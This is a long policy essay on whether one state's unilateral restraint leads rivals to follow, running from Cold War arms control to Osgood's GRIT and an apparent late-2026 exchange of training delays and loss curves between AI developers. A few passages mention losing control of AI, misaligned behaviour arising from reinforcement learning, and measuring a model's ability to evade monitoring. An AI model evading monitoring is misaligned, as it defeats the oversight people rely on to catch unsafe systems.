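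In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, and more than 30 other countries made the same promise. That December, 155 states voted for a United Nations resolution calling on all countries to do so, while Russia and China voted against it and India abstained. None of those three has made the promise. They are the only countries besides the United States that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, so the countries that followed had no such tests to give up.

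Compliance is unusually easy to check, because a destroyed satellite leaves debris that several countries can track, so difficulty of verification can't be why Russia and China refused. In a commentary published with Bidgood and Revill's study, Tong Zhao argues that the two countries now resist sensible proposals because they come from Washington, and that it would be better for a country outside the rivalry to make them. The pledge was endorsed by 54 space companies from 17 countries, which have a direct interest in keeping orbits clear.

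### A pause in risky virus research

In October 2014 the American government stopped funding new experiments that might make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. Scientists call such experiments gain-of-function research. The pause followed accidents at government laboratories that summer, including one that may have exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a new system for reviewing these experiments.

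The pause affected around 20 projects, and officials soon allowed some of them to continue. The affected scientists lost up to three years, but the country lost little. The pause bound only research funded by the American government. Officials asked privately funded scientists to stop too, but could not make them.

No other government is known to have announced a matching pause. The only foreign laboratories that had to comply were those that depended on American grants. Outsiders could not easily check whether others were doing this work, because it needs only an ordinary high-security laboratory and often becomes public only when someone publishes it.

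In January 2012, 39 influenza scientists from several countries had already agreed to stop similar experiments on bird flu for 60 days, and they ended up waiting a year. They included the leaders of the two teams whose work had caused the alarm, so nobody who signed had to stop while those rivals continued.

### South Africa's nuclear weapons

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had made six bombs by 1989, when F. W. de Klerk became president and decided to end the programme. Workers dismantled the bombs in secret, and in July 1991 the country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. De Klerk did not tell the public about the bombs until March 1993.

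By the time South Africa decided to give up its nuclear weapons, they had lost most of their purpose. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet threat was fading, and the government wanted to end its international isolation. Some observers also suspect that it did not want to leave the weapons to a government led by the African National Congress.

No other nuclear state followed South Africa in dismantling its weapons. South Africa had no nuclear-armed neighbour to influence, and nobody could copy the dismantling while it was secret. But giving up the weapons did help the region. Several neighbouring countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty around the same time, and in 1996 African states signed an agreement to keep the continent free of nuclear weapons, which would have made little sense while South Africa had its bombs.

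International inspectors then checked South Africa's account by comparing the uranium it declared with old production records. The government let them visit any site they asked to see, and they found no sign that it had kept anything back. The check was possible because South Africa wanted the inspectors to succeed. They also had a physical quantity to measure, unlike the visitors to America's former biological laboratories.

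### Did the example matter, or was the weapon useless anyway?

| Step taken alone | What the state lost | What others did | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons (US, 1969) | Little, given its nuclear arsenal | The Soviet Union signed a ban and secretly expanded its programme | Barely |
| Nuclear tests (Soviet Union, 1985–87) | About a year and a half of testing | The United States held more than 20 tests | For most tests |
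| Nuclear tests (US, 1992) | Some new designs, after 1,054 tests | China and France tested until 1996, then signed a ban | Except for very small tests |
| Destructive anti-satellite tests (US, 2022) | Almost nothing | Over 30 states joined, but Russia, China and India did not | Yes |
| Virus experiments (US, 2014–17) | Up to three years on some projects | No known government matched it | Barely |
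| Nuclear weapons (South Africa, 1989–91) | Six bombs with little remaining purpose | Neighbours joined a treaty, but no nuclear state disarmed | Yes, with its help |

These cases make it hard to judge how much one state's example influences others, because states tend to give up what they value least. Suppose states acting alone give up ten weapons that their generals already dislike, and rivals then drop eight of them. The rivals' generals may have disliked the weapons too, and the rivals may have dropped most of them anyway, so we could infer little from the 80% rate about whether rivals would give up a weapon that everybody wanted.

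The best evidence that one state's restraint can lead another to follow is the American moratorium on nuclear tests in 1992. Congress acted after the Soviet Union had stopped testing, even though the Bush administration still saw a use for tests and wanted to continue them. But many members of Congress had wanted to limit testing since the 1980s, so the Soviet halt had a smaller effect than changing their minds. It gave them a better argument and a good time to make it.

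The Soviet change of position on a biological weapons treaty is weaker evidence. It came soon after Nixon's announcement, but the Soviet Union was also quarrelling with China and wanted better relations with Washington. The treaty also had no inspections, so the Soviet Union could sign it without giving up its biological weapons, and it did.

The same case shows that uselessness can't explain everything either. American officials thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal, and some of their Soviet counterparts agreed, but the Soviet Union still built the largest biological weapons programme in history. A country that gives up something because it seems pointless can't count on its rival to agree.

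These cases also make renunciation look safer than it is, because governments that expected to lose a great deal by stopping alone mostly did not stop, so we rarely see what would have happened to them. None of the countries above suffered a disaster because it stopped, but all of them had chosen steps they thought they could take without serious loss. The Soviet moratorium of 1985 came closest to causing such a loss, and Soviet officials wanted to end it after 16 months without a response.

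From their three main cases, Bidgood and Revill tentatively conclude that one-sided steps work better once development of a weapon has levelled off and both sides have reached a similar stage. They add that other countries are more likely to respond to steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. The two recommendations conflict, because a state usually sacrifices little by giving up a weapon it has stopped improving. The test moratoria support the advice about timing. Much the same offer failed in 1985, when the Americans were still modernising their forces, and succeeded in 1991–92, when they had mostly finished. But relations between the two countries had improved so much by then that timing may explain only part of the difference.

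### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI development has not levelled off, and METR's estimates suggest that it has sped up. A leading developer is therefore closer to the position of the United States in 1985, when it had a modernisation programme to protect, than in 1992. China is at a different stage of AI development from the United States, so it could object to a joint halt much as Reagan did.

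AI's commercial value further weakens the comparison with biological weapons, which were not sold to the public. Nixon could close the American programme with an order because the government owned it. Private companies develop frontier AI, and their investors and customers expect better models. The pause in virus research is a closer match because it involved useful science, and it applied only to government-funded work.

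Nixon gave up biological weapons but not the biology behind them, and advances in that biology soon gave the Soviet Union a new reason to build weapons, as Ovchinnikov's campaign showed. A country that renounced only military AI would face the same problem, because its rivals could use civilian advances for military purposes. If it slowed all its AI research, it would add less to those advances but would give up far more than Nixon did.

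Verifying a slowdown in AI is also more like verifying limits on biological weapons than on nuclear ones, because a training run is easy to hide. Satellites can spot data centres, but the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. Christopher Park, in another commentary in Bidgood and Revill's study, describes a similar ambiguity in biotechnology, where greater openness may not make rivals more confident. He suggests that states could instead reveal how they supervise their defensive research, since this is less sensitive than the research itself. The AI equivalent would be to show a rival government how evaluators check a developer's work without revealing the model.

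Even when other countries follow, they may take years. The Biological Weapons Convention came almost two and a half years after Nixon's announcement, and the test ban came four years after the American moratorium. If the United States halted AI development and China could catch up in about a year, a response that slow would come too late to save the American lead. The United States still had nuclear weapons to protect it when the Soviet Union violated the convention, but a country overtaken in AI might have no comparable protection.

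The strongest reason to expect a better response is that uncontrolled AI could harm everyone, including the country that built it. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is afraid enough of losing control of AI will stop even if its rival races. Nixon likewise warned that biological weapons could cause global epidemics, and most states later agreed to ban them.

A shared danger restrains a government only if it believes the danger is real and applies to it. The Soviet Union prepared smallpox and plague as weapons, although either could have spread back to its own people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and continued the programme.

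## Can small one-sided steps lead to mutual slowing?

Most states that gave up weapons alone took one big step and then found out whether anyone would follow. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, thought a country could learn this with less risk by taking a series of small steps and watching how others responded to each. He called the method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT) and set it out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). If it works for AI, a developer can slow down a little, see what its rivals do, and then decide whether to slow further.

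### Osgood's rules

Osgood had in mind two enemies who each assume the worst about whatever the other does. A concession then looks like a trick or a sign of weakness, so many of his rules are meant to make concessions hard to misread.

1. Announce each step before taking it, and say that it belongs to a deliberate policy of reducing tension. Otherwise the other side has to guess why you stopped.
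2. Carry it out on schedule even if the other side has not replied, and keep taking steps for a considerable time, through setbacks.
3. Choose steps that the other side can check for itself.
4. Invite a reply but don't demand one. A demand turns the step into an opening bid, and the other side will bargain over it.
5. Keep the means to defend yourself. Osgood would not have touched the American nuclear deterrent, and he wanted each step small enough that a rival who exploited it would gain little.
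6. Enlarge later steps if the other side responds, and keep them small if it doesn't.

Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes two more. The steps should cover several fields, such as science and trade as well as weapons, and the opponent should not be able to predict them before they are announced. By 1980 Osgood had expanded the list to ten. In an article on GRIT that predates the study with Revill, Bidgood notes that the later list put much more weight on protecting the side that goes first.

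GRIT differs from tit for tat, the best-known strategy for repeated games. A tit-for-tat player cooperates on the first move and then copies whatever the other player did last. If two such players are already racing, they will race forever, because each copies the other's last move. A player using GRIT slows first and keeps slowing for several rounds even if the other player doesn't respond. This makes GRIT better at ending a race but easier to exploit.

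### What happened in the laboratory

Svenn Lindskold, a psychologist, tested parts of GRIT in a series of experiments built on the prisoner's dilemma. In one from 1981, 48 people each played 30 rounds against a simulated opponent that cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and every time in the last ten. After the tenth round, some participants got a note that said, in effect, "if you cooperate, I will". Others got an unconditional note in the spirit of GRIT, which said the opponent would cooperate because that was how both could earn the most points. The rest got no note. Both notes increased cooperation, but the unconditional one worked better, especially in the last ten rounds, when the opponent was easiest to exploit.

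Anthropic's June pledge to slow down if others verifiably did so has the same form as the first note, while its November delay is closer to the second.

Another experiment, with 96 people, varied who moved first. Participants cooperated more with an opponent who announced a conciliatory strategy and followed it, with some retaliation, than with one who cooperated half the time. This was true even when participants chose second and could have exploited a cooperative move they had already seen.

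A reputation for retaliating may help too. In *Retaliation level as a foundation for subsequent conciliation* (Lindskold, Bennett and Wayner, 1976), 60 women threatened a simulated opponent with a ten-point penalty if it didn't cooperate. When a participant carried out the threat, the opponent retaliated by taking 0, 5, 10 or 20 points, and later it began to make honest promises of cooperation. At first, participants who had lost 10 points, equal to the penalty they had imposed, responded to the promises more cooperatively than those who had lost 5 or 20. But copying every move isn't necessary, since a later experiment with 120 people found no advantage in adding tit for tat to GRIT.

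These results show that people often return goodwill, at least when the stakes are points in a game. They are much weaker evidence about whether the person who offers it ends up better off, because the experimenters decided in advance how the opponent would behave. A real company that kept cooperating with a rival that didn't would lose customers.

### Kennedy's test halt in 1963

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Five days later Nikita Khrushchev said the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. Within ten days of Kennedy's speech the two governments agreed to install a hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones.

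The sociologist Amitai Etzioni examined these months in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) and thought they fitted the psychological theory behind GRIT well. He also noted that each side had given up little. The United States had finished a large series of tests in 1962 and still had the results to analyse, and missiles were already making bombers less important. Both countries went on testing underground for nearly three decades.

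The United States had started the exchange without deciding how far to take it, and momentum had faded by the autumn, before Kennedy's assassination in November. Etzioni, quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly, explains that West Germany and other allies objected, an election year was approaching, and expectations of further agreements were too high. The Soviet Union had also begun to offer its own initiatives, so Washington "had to reciprocate if it were not to weaken the new spirit", but risked losing control of the process.

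GRIT probably did not guide Kennedy. Bidgood credits him with using it and found that Kennedy's papers list a copy of Osgood's book, which a man in Ann Arbor had sent him. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

It is also hard to say how much the speech caused. The Soviets had accepted the idea of a hotline in April, and Kennedy announced in the speech that they had already agreed to test-ban talks in Moscow. The missile crisis had frightened both governments, and the Soviet Union was falling out with China. The test halt probably helped talks that were already under way. A better test of GRIT would be a step taken before the rival had agreed to talk, such as Gorbachev's 1985 moratorium, which the United States never joined.

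### The withdrawals of 1991

President George H. W. Bush took a much larger step on 27 September 1991, when he announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, more than 2,000 in total. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on a battlefield or at sea, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts and the one-year halt to testing, and in January 1992 Bush and Yeltsin each went further.

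By mid-1992 the American ground-launched weapons had left Europe and the Soviet tactical weapons based in other republics were back in Russia, while a treaty would have taken years. Bidgood counts this as GRIT too, and it fits GRIT's rules better than the 1963 case does, because each side enlarged its offer after the other responded.

Bush and Gorbachev had an unusual reason to hurry. Soviet hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August. Nobody knew who would control thousands of small nuclear weapons if the country fell apart, and both leaders feared an accident. The American armed forces were also glad to be rid of many of their own small nuclear weapons, which had lost most of their purpose once Germany was united.

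The two sides did not follow Osgood's rule about checking, since they agreed on no inspections. American officials have since accused Russia of not keeping all its promises, and Russia still has many more tactical weapons than the United States. Informal steps let both countries move fast, but left them with no way to settle whether Russia had kept its promises.

### How a rival can tell a sincere step from a trick

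Osgood warned that an insincere step would achieve nothing, because allies and enemies would soon see through it. Later theorists explained more precisely how observers could judge sincerity by looking for a costly signal, which is an action that an actor without the intention it signals would not find worthwhile.

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). Leaders sink costs by spending something they cannot get back, for example by mobilising troops. They tie their hands by making it more damaging to back down later, for example with a public threat that voters would punish them for dropping. Fearon was writing about threats, and concluded that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this also makes war more likely. For promises of restraint, much depends on how hard the commitment is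 to undo. Anthropic tried to tie its hands with its 2023 promise to pause, but dropped the promise in February 2026. Six weeks of lost training would be a sunk cost, which no later change of policy could recover.

Andrew Kydd applied similar reasoning to trust in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). In his model, some states would cooperate if they expected the other side to, while others would take advantage of any state that did. A trustworthy state can show which kind it is by making a concession that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to make. Kydd's example was the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Gorbachev promised to cut 500,000 troops and withdraw thousands of tanks from Eastern Europe, giving up forces that the Soviet Union would have needed to attack the West.

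We can use the two payoff tables for AI developers to work out how large such a step has to be if we treat their numbers as weekly amounts instead of rankings. Suppose one of two racing developers considers slowing first. If it is sincere, it has the stag hunt payoffs: 3 if both slow, 1 if both race and 0 if it slows alone. If it is insincere, it has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs: 4 if it races while the rival slows, 2 if both race and 0 if it slows alone.

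A sincere developer therefore loses 1 for each week it slows alone, and an insincere one loses 2. Either gains 2 from a week in which the rival slows, because the sincere developer joins in and gets 3 instead of 1, while the insincere one keeps racing and gets 4 instead of 2. Now suppose the rival is sure to respond to any first step by slowing for four weeks.

| Length of the first step | Net gain if sincere | Net gain if insincere |
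|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 8 − 2 = 6 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| 6 weeks | 8 − 6 = 2 | 8 − 12 = −4 |
| 10 weeks | 8 − 10 = −2 | 8 − 20 = −12 |

A sincere developer and an insincere one would both slow alone for two weeks, so the rival learns nothing from a step that short. Neither would slow alone for ten weeks. Only a sincere developer would slow alone for more than four weeks but less than eight.

The rival can use the same numbers to decide how long to slow in reply. After a six-week step, it should slow for more than three weeks, so that a sincere developer doesn't regret having started, but less than six, so that an insincere one can't gain by faking. This is one reason for Osgood's rule about enlarging steps gradually. If the first developer sees only a 50% chance of a reply, the limits double to six and twelve weeks, because it has to discount the reply for the chance that none comes.

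Slowing alone signals sincerity only because it hurts an insincere developer more than a sincere one. That seems plausible if the insincere developer is a company that cares only about winning. But a delay that a company needed anyway, because its data centre or its data was not ready, hurts neither type much, so it reveals little about whether the company is sincere.

A developer can also be sincere about small steps and not about large ones. Bidgood cites the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's objection that GRIT has no mechanism to ensure that a party that acts in good faith on small matters will do so when the stakes are higher. This is a serious problem for AI, because the temptation to race ahead would be greatest just before a system could do research without people. Even a rival that matched every delay in 2026 might race at that point.

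### The exchange of November and December 2026

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applied signalling theory to AI. It used two kinds of cost in addition to Fearon's. An actor incurs installment costs over time, for example by accepting regular inspections. It incurs reducible costs upfront but may recover them later, as when a company invests in models that are easier to interpret and then sells them.

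The study gave Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude as one example, and treated it as a more effective signal of restraint than the safety analysis OpenAI published with GPT-4. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman objected to the comparison. But Anthropic did not explain its restraint publicly until March 2023, the month it released the model. This broke Osgood's first rule, so no rival could have responded while Anthropic was holding the model back.

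The companies were much more open in late 2026. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a measure of how good the company's models were after pretraining. The measure, perplexity, captures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

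Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wanted developers to use perplexity in shared safety standards, but conceded that publishing OpenAI's numbers "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". The numbers did give competitors information about OpenAI's pace. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis of the figures for METR, found that since early 2026 OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times as fast as between 2022 and 2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thanked the company for accepting a real disadvantage and called on Anthropic and Google to publish their figures too.

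Anthropic announced its training delay on 30 November. Later that day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested perplexity as a shared measure. The proposal built on Pachocki's article from the week before, so it was probably not a response to Anthropic's delay.

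Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI did point out that it had paused training in September "at a real competitive cost". But that pause followed a security failure, so it is weaker evidence of how much OpenAI would give up to prevent one.

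Jared Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published the company's loss curve, "responding in kind", and gave three reasons not to base limits on loss alone.

Loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. According to Kaplan's figures in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the company's o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thought companies could easily cheat by training a model in a way that worsens its loss without making it less capable. And if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.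 Besides loss, he wanted to track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

A limit on loss might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models that were equally good at prediction after pretraining. Their overall ability still rose over time, but only about half as fast as the best open models' did (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov doubts that anyone can assume the same of the leading companies' models, but if it is true of them, a limit that everybody obeyed could at most halve the speed of progress.

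| Move | What the company gave up | Could a rival check it? | Reply by 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI publishes its loss (22 November) | Some secrecy about its progress | No | Anthropic published its own |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (announced 30 November) | At least six weeks of pretraining time | Only through evaluators inside Anthropic | No known matching delay |
| OpenAI proposes limits (30 November) | Nothing until someone sets a limit | There is nothing to check yet | Kaplan's criticisms and alternative measures |
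| Anthropic publishes its loss (4 December) | Some secrecy about its progress | No | Too early to tell |

The trade of loss curves is the part of this exchange that most resembles GRIT. OpenAI published its curves first, admitted what it was giving up and asked others to join, and Anthropic published its own twelve days later. OpenAI may even have changed Anthropic's mind. Nathan Calvin, a commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that the material Anthropic removed from METR's November report included loss figures, though he has no inside knowledge. If he is right, Anthropic published in December the kind of data it had considered too sensitive a few weeks earlier.

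But publishing a graph did not slow either company down. The figures also showed how fast both were improving, which helps to recruit staff and attract investors, so an insincere company might well have published them too.

Anthropic's delay is the biggest sacrifice of the four moves, although outsiders can't tell how big. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reposted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). By the numbers in the worked example, a rival that believed him should slow for between three and six weeks. Five days is too short a time to conclude that no rival will slow.

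The announcement could have made such a reply easier. Osgood wanted actors to announce a step before taking it, but Anthropic disclosed the delay when it was already under way. Anthropic also tied any extension to its own progress on safety and security, so a rival that joined in would not obviously get anything more in return. Amodei presented the company's steps as showing that it believed in the law he was proposing, which suggests he was addressing legislators at least as much as competitors.

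The 14-day wait before using a new model for research would be easier to build on. It is an installment cost, and evaluators inside OpenAI could check a similar wait if the company gave them enough access. If OpenAI adopted a 14-day wait, Anthropic could move to 28 days, and so on towards Amodei's 60 to 90 days. Each increase would be too small to prove much about anyone's intentions, but it would give the companies practice in responding to each other's steps, and a rival that stopped responding would gain only days.

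The AI Futures Project wants to start with a much larger step. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that the best course is to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and "signal seriousness to China", then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires slowing for many years, much longer than the American lead, so the United States could not do it alone.

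A halt by every American developer would be harder to fake than a six-week delay. But the larger the first step, the longer China would have to slow down in return to make it worthwhile, and its public statements give little reason to expect a long slowdown. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a follower that wants to pace itself races until it has caught up. Kennedy and Khrushchev began with a hotline, and the White House has moved towards one for reporting AI incidents, a smaller step that China can easily reciprocate.

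### What antitrust law allows

Companies could reach a mutual slowdown faster by signing an agreement, but American antitrust law might forbid it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, whatever their purpose. Felstead points out that a joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

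Even if a court did ask about the reasons, safety might not be a good defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

Felstead shows how the legal risk grows with the commitment, using a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement, but high if they all sign a contract. Signing separately with the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would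 still halt another's product. A plaintiff would use the same commitments, notices and penalties that make a pause trustworthy to prove that the companies had conspired.

GRIT needs no contract. Companies may each slow down for their own reasons, even if they know their competitors are doing the same, since parallel conduct is not by itself an agreement. But Osgood's fourth rule can cause trouble, because inviting a competitor to restrict competition can be illegal even if the competitor never accepts. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, a publisher of coupon inserts, after its chief executive used an investor call to tell its main rival the terms on which Valassis would end a price war. Promising larger steps if a competitor reciprocates, as in Osgood's sixth rule, also begins to look like a bargain.

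The companies' choice of words therefore matters. According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed that laboratories "individually" adopt common limits, which sounds like parallel decisions. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman hoped the field could "agree" on them. Taken literally, that would be an agreement on what each company may produce.

Lawyers would presumably prefer a company to announce a limit, justify it by the safety of its own models and keep to it whatever others do. Anthropic's 14-day wait fits that description better than its June pledge, which depends on what competitors do. The legally safer form may also be more persuasive, since the unconditional note did better in the laboratory. But a company using this form can't openly offer to slow further if its rivals join in, and for a long delay it would want assurance that they will.

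Encouragement from the White House would not protect developers from antitrust law if they agreed to pause together. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that the tacit approval of officials did not protect oil companies that had worked together to raise prices. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants them to say when courts should weigh the benefits of a safety pause instead of condemning it automatically. A law requiring every frontier developer to stop at the same thresholds would be a cleaner solution, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. In June, Felstead thought Congress was unlikely to pass one soon, but it has become somewhat more likely since Democrats won the House.
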